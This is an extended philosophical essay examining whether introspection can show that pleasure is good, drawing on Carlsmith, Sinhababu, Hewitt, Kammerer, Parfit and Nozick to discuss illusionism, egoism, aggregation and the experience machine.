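Illusionists think people make a mistake of this kind about all their experience, because experience lacks the special qualities that introspection attributes to it, such as the redness of red or the awfulness of a burn. Keith Frankish, who defended the view under this name in 2016, thinks introspection misrepresents what goes on in the brain. Illusionists can accept that the cook is in pain, if this means that her burn makes her cry out, want relief and think of little else, but they deny that she is also aware of a private quality of painfulness.

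One reason to take illusionism seriously is that a complete account of the brain might explain why people believe in these qualities without mentioning the qualities themselves. People would then hold these beliefs whether or not they were true, which is what debunking arguments claim about moral beliefs. Schwitzgebel, who isn't defending illusionism, sees no reason why a neurosurgeon couldn't make someone judge that she was having an experience of red while preventing her from having one.

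Many people find illusionism about pain hard to believe, because a burn that only seems to hurt is hard to distinguish from one that does. An illusionist can reply that the burn does hurt, and that the critic is wrong only about what hurting is. Whether this reply works depends on whether describing what pain does leaves out how it feels, which philosophers have debated for decades.

If illusionism is true, there are no normative qualia. Hewitt's theory then fails, because on her view nothing else is good or bad in itself. Sinhababu might say that pleasure is whatever brain state people detect when they report feeling good, so introspection could still be reliable about when people have pleasure. But he also argues that people find goodness in pleasure the same way they find brightness in the experience of a lemon. If everyone's introspection is wrong about the brightness, the comparison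 gives no reason to trust it about the goodness.

François Kammerer argued in 2019 that illusionists face their own problem about value. Most people think that some situations are good or bad because of the conscious experiences in them. If illusionists agree, but say that nobody has experiences with the qualities people imagine, they may have to revise much of ordinary morality. If they reject the connection between consciousness and value, they have to explain why so many people are wrong about it. Kammerer didn't consider this a refutation of illusionism. In 2022 he argued that if materialism is true, phenomenal consciousness probably has no special importance for ethics, and that people should try to do ethics without basing it on sentience.

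Such an ethics could still condemn someone who burned the cook's hand on purpose, for instance on the grounds that the cook desperately wants the pain to stop. But that reason would be the one Street and Korsgaard give, that pain is bad because of the sufferer's attitude to it.

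## Does introspection show that pleasure is good, or only that it is pleasant?

Even if illusionism is false, pleasures share a felt quality, and people who attend to that quality are right about what it is like, hedonists still have to get from the claim that pleasure feels good to the claim that it is good. Carlsmith grants them those assumptions, and direct acquaintance with their own feelings, but argues that they can't get from the first claim to the second.

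His argument is a dilemma. If goodness is not part of the natural world, acquaintance with pleasure doesn't acquaint us with goodness, because pleasure is a natural thing. If goodness is part of the natural world, hedonists need a reason to think that "good" refers to pleasure rather than to some other part of it, and acquaintance with pleasure doesn't give them one.

### A nihilist who enjoys her bath

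Carlsmith imagines a hedonist talking to a nihilist, who thinks that nothing is good or bad. The nihilist admits that pleasure feels good, and that she is directly aware of how it feels and won't be wrong about that. The hedonist concludes that she can't be wrong about pleasure being good. She replies that she said only that it feels good, and meant this as a description of the feeling, much as she might describe a color.

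Her reply depends on a difference between the words "pleasant" and "profound". An experience that feels pleasant is pleasant, because "pleasant" only describes what the experience is like. But someone breathing laughing gas can have a thought that feels profound and discover an hour later that it was trivial. The nihilist thinks "good" is like "profound" in this respect, while hedonists think it works like "pleasant" when people apply it to their own feelings. Attending more closely to a pleasure won't settle this, because both sides already agree about what the pleasure is like.

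Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays against moral realism, accuses hedonists of exploiting a similar ambiguity. "Pleasure is good" might mean that pleasure is unobjectionable, other things being equal, and often something people come to want. Hardly anyone denies this, partly because it is so vague. But it could also mean that people should try to get as much pleasure as they can, that it is a mistake not to value every pleasure, and that no mental state without pleasure is desirable in itself. Gloor thinks that introspection supports at most the vague claim, and that hedonists add an unacknowledged norm about how to behave when they move to the more demanding one. He offers himself as a counterexample. If only his own life were at stake, he would rather have a short, easy life than work hard for millions of years of happiness, yet he doesn't suppose that pleasure feels any different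 to him than it does to hedonists.

Gloor's two claims leave out a more modest one, that every pleasure is good to some degree. Someone can believe this without thinking that she must maximize pleasure, and Sinhababu uses the argument from disagreement, not introspection, to cast doubt on other values. Gloor's preference for a short life doesn't refute the modest claim, because people often don't want things they admit are good. But his example does raise a problem. If he and a hedonist have the same feeling and disagree about whether it gives them a reason to do anything, either one of them has overlooked part of the feeling or they are disagreeing about something other than the feeling.

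### If goodness lies beyond nature

Non-naturalists usually hold that goodness depends on natural facts without being one of them. On this view, if pleasure is good, goodness is a further property of every pleasure, and in the standard version it has no effects. Carlsmith asks what would happen if eating bricks had this property instead. Wendell, the neighbor in his story, would enjoy the same hot bath just as much and would still believe that his enjoyment was good, because nothing that caused the belief would have changed. It is hard to see how a belief so unconnected with goodness could be knowledge of it.

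A non-naturalist might object that the story is impossible because, if pleasure is good, it is necessarily good, just as seven and five necessarily make twelve. But this doesn't explain how Wendell found out that goodness goes with pleasure. It doesn't favor hedonism either, since people who believe in other values can say the same about them. If Allan wronged Phoebe by putting her in the experience machine, perhaps doing so was necessarily wrong.

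Hedonists could add a faculty of rational intuition that recognizes goodness, but Carlsmith points out that Wendell can then claim to have used it when he watched Allan. Allan had left an unconscious android in Phoebe's place so that her family wouldn't notice, and Wendell wanted to take an axe to the vat that held Phoebe and free her. He describes his intuition as being about Allan's overriding a decision that was hers to make, not about whether her life or the world became less pleasant. If Wendell can use rational intuition to recognize that his bath is good, hedonists need some further reason to deny that he also used it when he watched Allan.

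They could say instead that introspection itself reaches beyond the natural world. Carlsmith sets out an argument they might give:

1. Pleasure has the non-natural property of being good.
2. People are directly acquainted with pleasure.
3. Anyone directly acquainted with pleasure is directly acquainted with all its properties.
4. So people are directly acquainted with the non-natural goodness of pleasure.

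Line 3 is too strong. Wendell's pleasure might be his thousandth that year, and he isn't acquainted with that property. Perhaps he is acquainted with all its felt properties, but even this is controversial, because someone who glances at a speckled hen may have an experience of many speckles without being able to tell how many. And if line 3 is limited to felt properties, the argument fails, because non-naturalists don't think that goodness is a felt property.

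In *Renewed Acquaintance*, Gertler (2012) defends a limited form of acquaintance, in which the reality of an experience and the person's grasp of that reality intersect in some introspective judgments. Her claim is about phenomenal qualities, so anyone who wants to extend it to goodness must first show that goodness is one of them.

In his 2016 dissertation, *Pleasure, suffering and the experience of value*, Bastian Stern argues that experiences are pleasant because people experience them as good. He then asks whether acquaintance with this apparent value makes beliefs about it especially resistant to doubt. One proposal he considers is that people are in direct contact with the value of pleasure, just as naive realists think that someone who sees a tomato is in direct contact with the tomato itself, not with an inner picture of it. Another takes the most appealing account he can find of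 how acquaintance justifies beliefs about what experience is like, and applies it to goodness. He rejects both proposals and concludes that acquaintance doesn't make the belief that pleasure is good especially secure.

Hedonists might still think that pleasure's seeming good is some evidence that it is good. According to the entry on pleasure in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pleasure "presents as good and attractive", and so does everything else that "appears aglow in its light". When a woman is delighted by her friend's success, the success seems good to her as well as the delight. Hedonists have to trust one of these appearances and dismiss the other. They can say that introspection covers only the delight, because the success is outside her mind. But that is a reason to be less sure that the success happened, and not clearly a reason to be less sure that it would be good.

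In *Hedonic value*, Rachels (1998) claims more cautiously that a severely painful experience gives the person having it evidence that it is bad in some way, though other evidence could outweigh this. Whether he is right depends partly on what counts as evidence. On one common view, an observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The burned cook's pain would feel the same to her whether or not it had a non-natural badness, so by this test the feeling is no evidence of such badness. On a more generous view, whenever something seems true to a person, she has some reason to believe it. The cook then has evidence that her pain is bad, but Wendell also has evidence that Allan acted wrongly.

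If non-natural goodness affects what people find when they introspect, it must also help explain what they then say and do. But scientists generally think that physical events have only physical causes. Carlsmith adds that such a theory should make predictions, for instance about the moral views of aliens. Believers in rational intuition face similar difficulties, but they can at least point to mathematics, where people also seem to know about things that have no effects.

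Carlsmith has some sympathy for a response he calls the mystery view. People who think that consciousness isn't physical face a similar problem. If physical causes fully explain why the cook says "I am conscious", it is hard to see how she could be saying it because she is conscious. Someone who is sure that this problem has a solution, even though nobody has found it, may suspect that the same solution would explain how people know about goodness. But the unknown solution might also apply to mathematics and to Wendell's judgment about Allan, so the mystery view gives hedonism little support.

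### Is goodness like brightness?

Sinhababu compares noticing the goodness of pleasure to noticing the brightness of yellow. When lemon yellow replaces black in his visual field, he can tell that the field has become brighter. When he considers pleasure increasing, he can come to believe that things are better than they were. If the comparison holds, someone who has noticed how a pleasure feels needs no further step to find that it is good.

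Carlsmith replies that people can trust their judgments about brightness because brightness is part of how yellow looks to them. The comparison therefore helps only if goodness is part of how pleasure feels. Non-naturalists can't say that it is, and naturalists who say so are assuming the claim they need to support.

Suppose a man said that a shade of yellow looked the same to him as to everyone else, but that his experience of it wasn't bright. We would think he had misunderstood the word "bright". The nihilist says that pleasure feels the same to her as to everyone else but isn't good, and most people can understand her, even if they think she is wrong. Sinhababu can compare her to someone who denies that water is H2O. But then goodness is no longer much like brightness, because people didn't find out that water was H2O just by looking at it.

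Deliciousness may be a better comparison. Sinhababu holds that people discover it by tasting food, not by reasoning, but he also thinks that what is delicious depends on the tastes of individuals and groups. If a diner finds a curry delicious, her companion can dislike it without making a mistake. Perhaps when she attends to her pleasure, she similarly learns only that it appeals to her. He could answer that the pleasure, unlike the curry, is part of her experience, so it is an objective fact that she is having a pleasant experience. Street could agree with that and still say that the value of the experience depends on the diner's attitudes.

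Sinhababu considers the objection that introspection reveals some value other than moral value. He thinks pleasure clearly isn't good in the way that a knife or a play is. But Wendell might find that his pleasure is good for him, which is compatible with its making no moral difference to anyone else. Sinhababu replies by telling people to introspect and see, and he cites philosophers who report finding the value of pleasure evident. He also offers a theory of what moral concepts mean, which suggests that the reports aren't enough to answer the objection.

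### If goodness is a natural property

Naturalists can avoid the problem about eating bricks because, on their view, people can learn about goodness as they learn about other natural things. Carlsmith agrees that this puts naturalists in a much better position than their opponents. But if people can learn about goodness in this way, naturalists have less need for a special kind of access to pleasure.

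A naturalist has to explain why "good" refers to one natural property rather than another. The definition of the word might settle this, or the word might refer to whatever property regulates its use, or to whatever property plays a certain role in the morality people would reach if their views matured. The naturalist can then investigate which things have the property. Carlsmith thinks acquaintance contributes little to either task. Wendell, for example, can't tell which theory of the word "good" is correct by attending to his bath.

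Carlsmith imagines a hedonist trying to persuade Wendell to keep his belief about the bath and give up his belief about Allan. The hedonist relies on Rawlette's theory, on which there is no gap between felt goodness and moral goodness. Wendell accepts that he is directly acquainted with the pleasantness of his bath, but he doubts the hedonist's further claim that goodness is pleasantness by definition. When the hedonist offers to send him the relevant chapter, Wendell asks whether direct acquaintance will show him that the chapter is right. It won't, because the chapter is about where a concept comes from and what it means. If Wendell accepts the definition, he can say that he is acquainted with the goodness of his bath, but this just repeats what he had already granted about its pleasantness.

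The conversation shows that Wendell needs an argument before he has reason to accept Rawlette's theory, but not that he needs one to know that his bath is good. Children can tell that a tomato looks red without knowing any theory of color concepts. If Rawlette is right about the idea of goodness, Wendell may recognize goodness in his bath just as easily, even while he disputes her theory. But he can't use that recognition to show that the theory is true. It also gives him no reason to change his mind about Allan, because finding goodness in a bath doesn't rule out goodness elsewhere.

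In *Hedonism as the Explanation of Value*, Brax (2009) argues instead that pleasure makes many of our beliefs about value true and causes most of them, and that this role in explaining value justifies reducing value to pleasure. Carlsmith's dilemma calls for an argument of this kind, but one could assess much of it by studying what leads people to call things good, without any special acquaintance with pleasure.

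Carlsmith also suspects that naturalists and nihilists may disagree only about words. Both believe in pleasant experiences, and naturalists don't think goodness is anything further. He quotes Stern, who cares a great deal whether pleasure is good in the way it strikes people as good, but doesn't see why anyone should care about a property just because it regulates the use of a word. A hedonist might reply that nobody needs a reason to care about pleasure, and that the cook wants her hand to stop hurting whatever philosophers call the pain. But the nihilist wants to avoid burns too. To disagree with the nihilist about more than words, a hedonist has to make a claim the nihilist would deny, such as that everyone should feel a certain way about pleasure and pain.

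### What everyone should feel

Sinhababu concedes that if goodness is pleasure in the way water is H2O, someone may know that pleasure is present without being in a position to know that goodness is. He therefore needs to explain how introspection can detect goodness as well as pleasure, and his explanation begins with empathy.

If you feel sad when you see a friend, your feeling represents hers accurately if she is sad too, because the two feelings are alike, and misrepresents it if she is happy. Sinhababu suggests that moral feelings represent things in the same way. Horror at the outbreak of a war is accurate because it is unpleasant, like the suffering the war will cause. Delight would be inaccurate, except about a rare war that left the world with more pleasure overall. He calls a feeling "isohedonic" with what it represents when both are pleasant or both are unpleasant. He also holds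 that calling something good means that hope and delight objectively represent it. Since pleasure shares the pleasant character of hope, he concludes that introspection can reveal pleasure's moral value.

He only sketched this view in his paper on the epistemic argument. Sinhababu later developed it into what he calls the Universality Argument, which has three premises:

- **U1.** Something is good if and only if it should please all metaphysically possible moral perceivers.
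- **U2.** Something should please a perceiver if and only if it makes pleasure accurate for that perceiver.
- **U3.** Something makes pleasure accurate for all metaphysically possible moral perceivers if and only if it is pleasure.

According to the three premises, being good is the same as being something that should please everyone, which is the same as making everyone's pleasure accurate, which is the same as being pleasure. If all three are true, something is good if and only if it is pleasure.

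U1 is a claim about what "good" means. A moral perceiver is anyone who can have pleasant or unpleasant feelings and take them to represent something objective, so Tolkien's hobbits count as possible moral perceivers. U1 concerns what should please all these beings, even though no single thing does. Sinhababu similarly analyzes right actions as those that should please everyone, for instance by making the people who did them proud, and virtues as character traits that everyone should admire. These analyses don't settle which things are good. Someone who thinks that famine is good has a coherent but false view about what should please everyone. A nihilist can also accept U1 and hold that nothing should please everyone.

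Many philosophers would rather explain moral concepts in terms of what people have reason to do than in terms of feeling. Sinhababu replies that moral beliefs don't motivate action by themselves. People go on eating meat while believing that it is wrong, and attempts to change people's sexual orientation have repeatedly failed even when those people thought it would be morally better to change. Feelings, by contrast, readily cause moral beliefs. This is some support for connecting morality with feeling. But a belief can be about action without moving anyone to act, as when a driver understands that a sign forbids parking and parks there anyway.

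U2 identifies "should" with accuracy. Someone who looks at a triangle and has an experience of a trapezoid isn't seeing as she should. Sinhababu says that someone delighted by a famine likewise isn't feeling as he should, because his delight doesn't correspond to the famine. This would let a naturalist explain what people should feel without adding anything to the natural world. Suppose a demon will torture a village unless you are pleased about a famine. In one sense you should be pleased, but that wouldn't make the famine good. U2 also explains this case, because the threat doesn't make your pleasure accurate.

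The nihilist can still ask why accuracy of this kind matters. A man who is amused by other people's misfortunes may say that he isn't trying to depict them, and his amusement may not cause him the kind of trouble that inaccurate eyesight would, such as walking into things. Sinhababu defends reducing "should" to accuracy by comparing it with the reduction of water to H2O, which let chemists explain why water is liquid at room temperature. The reduction of "should" is supposed to explain why everyone should be horrified by the suffering of people in poverty. But while the alchemists already knew that water was a liquid, the nihilist doesn't accept that everyone should be horrified by anything, so she doesn't yet see anything to explain.

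### The disgust experiments

Sinhababu's evidence for connecting moral concepts with feeling includes the experiments with bad smells and irritating typography that he also uses against moral intuition. Simone Schnall and colleagues reported the effect of smells in 2008, and Simon Laham, Adam Alter and Geoffrey Goodwin reported the effect of typography in 2009. Sinhababu thinks the extra displeasure affected people's moral beliefs much as yellow light on a white wall can make people think the wall is yellow.

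Later research casts doubt on the effect of disgust. In 2015, Justin Landy and Goodwin, who had worked on the typography experiment, combined 50 published and unpublished studies in which experimenters induced disgust unrelated to the actions people were judging. On average, disgust made judgments harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, which would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th if the judgments followed a bell curve. The effect was strongest for smells and tastes. But when Landy and Goodwin corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the estimate fell to −0.01.

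A replication across several laboratories also failed to find the effect. In a 2011 experiment with 57 participants, Kendall Eskine and colleagues reported that a bitter drink made people's moral judgments harsher. In 2020, Eric Ghelfi and colleagues published the results of 11 repetitions, with 1,137 participants in total, and found no reliable difference between those who had the bitter drink and the rest.

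Feelings may still influence moral belief, despite these results. A person's guilt is about what she did, and a smell in the room isn't, so guilt might affect her judgment even if the smell doesn't. Because experimenters can decide who is exposed to a smell, the studies seemed to show that displeasure causes harsher judgments. Without that evidence, it is harder to tell whether a woman thinks she did wrong because she feels guilty, or feels guilty because she thinks she did wrong. The same uncertainty affects Sinhababu's earlier argument that moral intuition is unreliable because it works through emotion.

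### Do feelings represent by resemblance?

U3 concerns what makes a feeling accurate. Sinhababu argues that a representation can be accurate because it resembles what it represents, and proposes that moral feelings are accurate in this way. A good portrait looks like its subject, an accurate quotation contains the same words as the original, and "vroom" represents the sound of a car better than "oink" does because it sounds more like a car. If so, pleasure accurately represents pleasure, whoever feels it, because the two are alike.

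Sinhababu chooses likeness mainly because it sets the same standard for everyone, and he thinks it is the simplest standard that does. If aliens saw lemons as purple, both their experience and ours might be accurate, because each would reliably respond to the same feature of lemons. He accepts this about color but not about morality. If the aliens are pleased by famine, he thinks we disagree with them and can't both be right. So he rejects the view that a moral feeling is accurate about whatever normally causes it, and the view that a culture's standards decide whether it is accurate. He also considers the rule that each pleasure is accurate only about itself, which is simpler but would give every pleasure a different object and lead to egoism.

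But many things don't resemble what they represent. The word "red" needn't be red, and a high reading on a thermometer needn't be hot. Fear is a closer comparison to moral horror, because it is an unpleasant feeling about something. A hiker's fear of a cliff seems accurate if the cliff is dangerous, although the cliff doesn't feel anything. Moral horror might represent wrongness the way fear represents danger.

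Likeness also isn't the only possible universal standard of accuracy. A photographic negative represents a scene accurately by being dark where the scene is light. If moral feelings worked like negatives, everyone's pleasure would be accurate about displeasure, and everyone should hope for suffering. Sinhababu can say that likeness is simpler, and few people will be tempted by the alternative. But simplicity helps us choose a standard only if a universal one exists, and the nihilist thinks none does.

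U3 also fits badly with what Sinhababu says about actions and character. Together, U2 and U3 imply that only pleasure should please everyone. But on his analysis, right actions and virtuous traits should please everyone too, and an act of making peace isn't a pleasure. Sinhababu earlier suggested that admiration for a peacemaker matches the happiness she wanted to bring about, or the happiness people like her typically bring about. This is a reasonable extension of the theory, but it makes a pleasant feeling accurate about something that is only connected with pleasure. He then has to explain why no other connection would do, for example why people couldn't accurately admire honesty for its own sake.

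Phoebe's kidnapping is a further test. She has more pleasure in the experience machine than she had before, but Wendell is horrified. If moral feelings ought to resemble what people in the situation feel, it seems Wendell should be pleased for her. He can admit that his horror doesn't resemble her contentment. But his horror is about Allan overriding her refusal, not about her contentment, and overriding a refusal has no feeling of its own that horror could resemble. Sinhababu can point to the pain that such kidnappings usually cause, but he would have to give up hedonism to accept that Allan's act itself makes horror accurate.

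Likeness is a plausible standard for empathy because someone empathizing with Phoebe is trying to feel what she feels. Other moral feelings often have a different aim. If Phoebe's mother discovered the vat, she would probably grieve for her daughter. It would be strange to tell her that her grief was inaccurate because Phoebe was enjoying herself.

### How the two arguments support each other

Sinhababu would answer that beliefs like Wendell's come from an unreliable process, so they are no objection to U3. Here he uses his argument from reliability to defend the Universality Argument. He also does the reverse. If someone objects that introspection can't detect moral value, he replies that moral value is pleasure, which introspection can detect.

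This need not be circular. Dismissing Wendell's belief requires only the claim that other ways of forming moral beliefs are unreliable, which doesn't assume that introspection detects value. But dismissing that belief only removes an objection to U3. The positive case for the premises has to come from studying moral concepts and how feelings represent things. If that case succeeds, it shows that goodness is pleasure without anyone having to introspect goodness. Wendell then learns by introspection that he is feeling pleasure, much as a chemist sees that there is water in a glass, and he needs the theory to infer that the pleasure is good.

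His belief about goodness is then no more secure than the theory. Someone who thinks that each of the three premises is 80% likely, independently of the others, should think it only about 51% likely that all three are true. Being almost certain that her bath is pleasant gives her no reason to raise that figure.

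## Does the argument extend to everyone's pleasure and rule out other values?

If Wendell does learn by introspection that the pleasure of his bath is good, he learns this only about one experience of his own, while he is having it. Hedonistic utilitarians also believe that everyone's pleasure is good, that people should aim at the largest total of it, and that nothing else matters except as a means.

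### From one person's pleasure to everyone's

Sinhababu accepts that nobody can introspect another person's pleasure, so he argues from similarity. If someone else has an experience exactly like the one he has when he looks at a lemon, her experience must be bright too, because brightness belongs to the experience itself. Likewise, if her pleasure is exactly like his, it must be equally good. He reasons the same way about his own pleasures next year, which he can't introspect now either.

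The argument works if goodness is an intrinsic property of the experience. But some properties aren't intrinsic, since two new coins can be exactly alike although only one is mine. An egoist can say that he finds his pleasure to be good for him, and that being good for him, like being his, isn't intrinsic to the pleasure. His neighbor's identical pleasure is then good for the neighbor, and the egoist has no reason to promote it.

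Sidgwick took this position seriously. He thought an egoist could escape the proof of utilitarianism by claiming only that his own happiness is the ultimate end for himself, without affirming that it is also part of universal good. Moore thought it absurd to call such egoism rational. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), he complained that Sidgwick never defined phrases like "the ultimate rational end for himself". Moore thought that although a pleasure can belong to someone, its goodness can't. If it is good that Wendell's pleasure exists, this is as true for his neighbor as for Wendell. That is a fair objection to an egoist who calls his pleasure simply good, but not to one who claims only that he has reason to pursue it.

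Sinhababu declines to affirm that friendship or honesty is good in itself, because introspection doesn't show that it is. So it is also hard for him to object when the egoist declines, for the same reason, to affirm that other people's pleasure is good, unless there is some reason to think that the goodness people find in pleasure is goodness for everyone.

Hewitt gives two such reasons. One is that people in pain feel that anyone who can help ought to, not just that they themselves have reason to get rid of the pain. The other is that felt badness is too simple to contain a reference to any particular person or action. On her view, duties come from combining the badness of the feeling with knowledge of what would prevent it. If the cook and a bystander are equally able to relieve the cook's burn, they have equal reason to do so, other things being equal.

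These reasons seem to conflict. If the feeling is too simple to refer to anyone, it is hard to see how the cook could feel that bystanders ought to help her. Hewitt can reply that the cook feels only that the pain ought not to exist, and that the bystanders' duty follows from this. But that reply won't persuade someone who finds nothing in his own pain beyond an urgent wish to be rid of it. Hewitt doesn't expect introspection to settle the question, since people's theories may influence what they find.

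Another of her arguments draws on Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). An egoist who saves for his retirement cares about the pleasure of an old man because that man will be him. Parfit imagined an operation that replaces some of his own cells with copies of Greta Garbo's. He would survive if surgeons replaced a few cells but not if they replaced them all, and there is no plausible point at which one more cell would make the difference. Parfit concluded that being the same person over time consists in connections such as memories and shared desires, which come in degrees.

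If so, Hewitt argues, the egoist has two options. He can name an exact number of cells beyond which the later person's pain stops giving him a reason to act, but nobody has any evidence for such a number. Or he can say that the reason weakens as the connections do. She finds this arbitrary too, since the connections have no more to do with how the pain will feel than the color of his future self's shirt does.

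The comparison with shirts is unfair, because people do care whether someone will remember their lives and finish what they started. But an egoist who appeals to what people care about is no longer relying on introspection. He can't introspect tomorrow's pleasure any more than he can introspect his neighbor's. He could claim instead that only his present pleasure matters, but then he would have almost no reason to do anything, since actions mostly affect later experiences. So the egoist, like the utilitarian, has to go beyond what he introspects, and introspection doesn't favor either view.

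Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, return to their evolutionary argument against egoism. Even if the argument succeeds, it only removes the egoist's reason to think that nobody else's pleasure matters, without giving him a reason to think that other people's pleasure does matter.

Another argument for egoism starts from doubt about whether other people have minds. Barta (2020), in *Epistemic Barriers and Practical Dualism*, argues that people who have some doubt about this end up with Sidgwick's dualism, the view that they have reason to follow both egoism and utilitarianism. But a small doubt shouldn't make much difference. A utilitarian who is 99% sure that her neighbor feels pain can give his pain 99% of the weight she would give it if she were certain.

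### Adding pleasures up

A nurse has a free afternoon and two patients, Ann and Ben. If she divides her time between them, each will get 5 units of pleasure. If she spends it all with Ann, Ann will get 10 and Ben none. Assuming that we can compare intensities of pleasure between people, the totals are equal, so a utilitarian has to say that the outcomes are equally good. If Ann would get 11, the utilitarian has to say that it is better for the nurse to spend the whole afternoon with her, even though Ben would get nothing.

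Many people would rather the nurse divided her time, and introspection can't show that they are wrong. Ann can attend only to her own pleasure and Ben only to his, so nobody can find by introspection that the two outcomes are equally good. Much the same is true within one life, since Ann never has an experience of 10 units of pleasure if she has 5 today and 5 tomorrow.

Sinhababu says in a footnote that hedonism yields utilitarianism when combined with suitable principles about aggregation and consequences. He thinks it is a conceptual truth that more goodness makes a situation better, other things being equal. But someone who cares about equality will deny that other things are equal when Ben gets nothing.

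Hewitt thinks that adding up value across people needs no separate principle, because value is a concrete thing that exists in people's experiences, and concrete things add up. If there is a penny in each corner of a table, there are at least four pennies on the table, and the later ones count as much as the first. She admits that many goods become less valuable as they accumulate. A fifth slice of pizza is worth less than the first because pizza is good for satisfying hunger and giving pleasure, and by the fifth slice it does little of either. But a pleasure that is good just because of how it feels can't become less good because other people are enjoying themselves, and it can't matter who has it. Favoring equal shares would require a further moral principle, and she thinks nobody has shown how such a principle could be objectively true.

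But not every concrete quantity adds up as pennies do. Two cups of tea at 60 degrees contain twice as much heat as one, but pouring them into a pot doesn't produce tea at 120 degrees. Each cup's temperature is as real as its heat, and doesn't depend on the other cup. Hewitt has good reason to say that two pleasures contain more pleasure than one, but this doesn't settle whether the goodness of a whole world works like heat or like temperature. Someone who thinks that the average or the position of the worst off matters can agree with her about how good each experience is.

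She could reply that averages and shares aren't experiences, so nothing about them can be good in itself. But a total isn't an experience either. Hewitt treats addition as the method people should use unless they have evidence for another, and the case for adding depends mostly on that assumption.

The default, simple addition, leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. If ten billion people have excellent lives, each containing 100 more units of pleasure than of displeasure, the total is a trillion units. A world of more than a trillion people, each with only one more unit of pleasure than of displeasure, has a higher total. By addition that world is better, although everyone in it has a life barely worth living. Parfit thought this was a reason to reject simple addition. He suggested to Hewitt that a thing's value might depend partly on how many others of its kind exist.

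Hewitt answers that this would make the same happiness count for less in a crowded world than in an emptier one, even though it feels no different. She therefore accepts that the larger world would be better, and offers two considerations to make this easier to believe. The first is that nobody will ever face the choice, because each additional person uses resources just to stay alive, and the same resources would produce more happiness if fewer people shared them. This seems too confident, since a meal usually gives more pleasure to a hungry person than to someone who has eaten well. Past a certain point, supporting another modest life may add more happiness than using the same resources to improve an excellent one. Even if the best population's lives were better than barely tolerable, it could still be much larger and poorer than most people would choose.

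Second, Hewitt suggests that people's feelings about the two worlds may be poor evidence. People sympathize with the individuals they imagine, each of whom is worse off in the larger world, and they have little grasp of what a trillion lives amount to. This may well explain their reaction, but to show that the larger world is better, Hewitt still needs her argument for addition.

### From the only known good to the only good

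If everyone's pleasure is good and nobody knows of anything else that is, Sinhababu's paper recommends doubting other values rather than denying them. This difference can affect what people do.

Suppose a family promised their dying father that they would keep his piano. Selling it would give them 2 more units of pleasure than keeping it, and no one else would be affected. If they are hedonists who deny that promises matter in themselves, they should sell. But if they only doubt that promises matter in themselves, they might allow a 10% chance that keeping this one is good in itself, to a degree worth 50 units of pleasure. That chance has an expected value of 5 units, which is more than the 2 they would gain by selling, so they should keep the piano.

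But she should also consider the chance that keeping such a promise is bad in itself. If she thinks this equally likely and equally important, the two possibilities cancel out and she should sell after all. Doubt therefore changes her decision only if she thinks people's moral convictions are at least slightly more reliable than guesses. Sinhababu can accept this, because a process can be too unreliable to justify belief and still be right more often than chance.

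To rule out other values, hedonists need to show that goodness is nothing but pleasure. Introspection alone can't show this, as Sinhababu's comparison suggests. Someone who looks at a lemon may notice that its yellow is bright, but she would be wrong to conclude that only yellow is bright, since white can be bright too.

In his later essay, Sinhababu claims that pleasure is goodness. His earlier paper says that disagreement and introspection together suggest this identity, but they support it only by leaving pleasure as the one good that anybody knows about. If he used the identity to deny that friendship is good in itself, he would have no more evidence against its goodness than when he only doubted it. The Universality Argument could give him independent support, but his denial would then depend on that argument's premises.

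### The experience machine

Robert Nozick offered the best-known argument against hedonism in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could make people think they were writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank. They would choose their experiences from a large library, coming out briefly every two years to choose more. Inside the machine, they would believe it was really happening. Nozick thought that most people would refuse to use it, and that by realizing this they learn that something besides experience matters to them.

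Hewitt replies first that hedonists have their own reasons to refuse the tank. A man in the tank can't help anyone else, and he can't protect himself if the machine breaks down. Pleasure and pain also help people look after their future. The surgeon Paul Brand gave gloves and socks with pressure sensors to leprosy patients who had lost feeling in their hands and feet. The system warned them when they were hurting themselves, but they ignored the warnings. When he had it cause pain in a part of the body that could still feel pain, they switched the system off. Hewitt concludes that people need pain they can't easily escape, and that a life in the tank would remove it.

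Nozick anticipated some of this and asked readers to suppose that everyone could plug in, so that nobody outside would need help. Hewitt doubts that people could build machines good enough to look after everyone, but this is more a prediction about technology than a defense of hedonism. She then asks what would be left to do if machines had solved every problem, leaving no disease to cure and nothing useful to discover. She thinks plugging in would look quite reasonable in that world, and notes that people already cut themselves off from the world for a while when they watch films or sleep.

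Someone might still want real friends in that world, and Hewitt accepts that many people value such things for their own sake. But she distinguishes valuing something from its having objective value. Nozick later wrote that contact with reality is important whether or not people desire it, and that this is why they desire it. Hewitt answers that he needs evidence that people's desires reflect what is objectively important. On her view, pleasure doesn't need such evidence because its goodness is part of how it feels. This answer will satisfy only those who already accept her account of pleasure.

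Hewitt also explains why people would value other things even if only pleasure were good. A couple who keep calculating how much pleasure their relationship will bring are unlikely to become close. Scientists who love truth for its own sake may persist through years of fruitless work and then discover something useful. So a hedonist should often encourage people to treat friendship and knowledge as good in themselves. If Hewitt is right, people would refuse Nozick's experience machine whether or not hedonism were true, so their refusal is weaker evidence against hedonism than Nozick supposed.

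Life in an experience machine is designed to feel just like the life it imitates, so introspection can't detect any difference in value between them that isn't a difference in feeling. If real friendship is better than imaginary friendship, a person in the machine would find no sign of it by attending to her experience. Her failure to find one is therefore no reason to think that the two are equally good, and it isn't evidence for hedonism.

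### Other values people claim to find

Some rival claims also start from introspection. In *Consciousness Is Sublime* (*Ergo*, 2025), Niikawa argues that consciousness has an aesthetic value of its own. He recalls the awe he felt at the Icelandic wilderness and at Notre-Dame in flames, and says he sometimes feels awe when he attends to his own consciousness. Three features of consciousness inspire it: its mysterious relation to the physical world, its importance for well-being, and its organized complexity. He holds that awe at something gives a person some reason to believe it is sublime, unless other evidence defeats that reason, and he finds no such evidence in the case of consciousness.

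Sinhababu could reply that awe is an emotion. *Is pleasure the only intrinsic good* (2009), a blogger's account of an early draft of his paper, attributes to him the view that all ethical judgments come from either emotional perception or phenomenal introspection. On this view, Niikawa uses introspection to attend to his consciousness, but awe leads him to call it sublime. Introspection would show only that the awe is, on the whole, pleasant. Sinhababu can say this without assuming that pleasure is the only good, since his case against emotional perception rests on disagreement. But he must show that the belief in pleasure's goodness doesn't come from emotion too.

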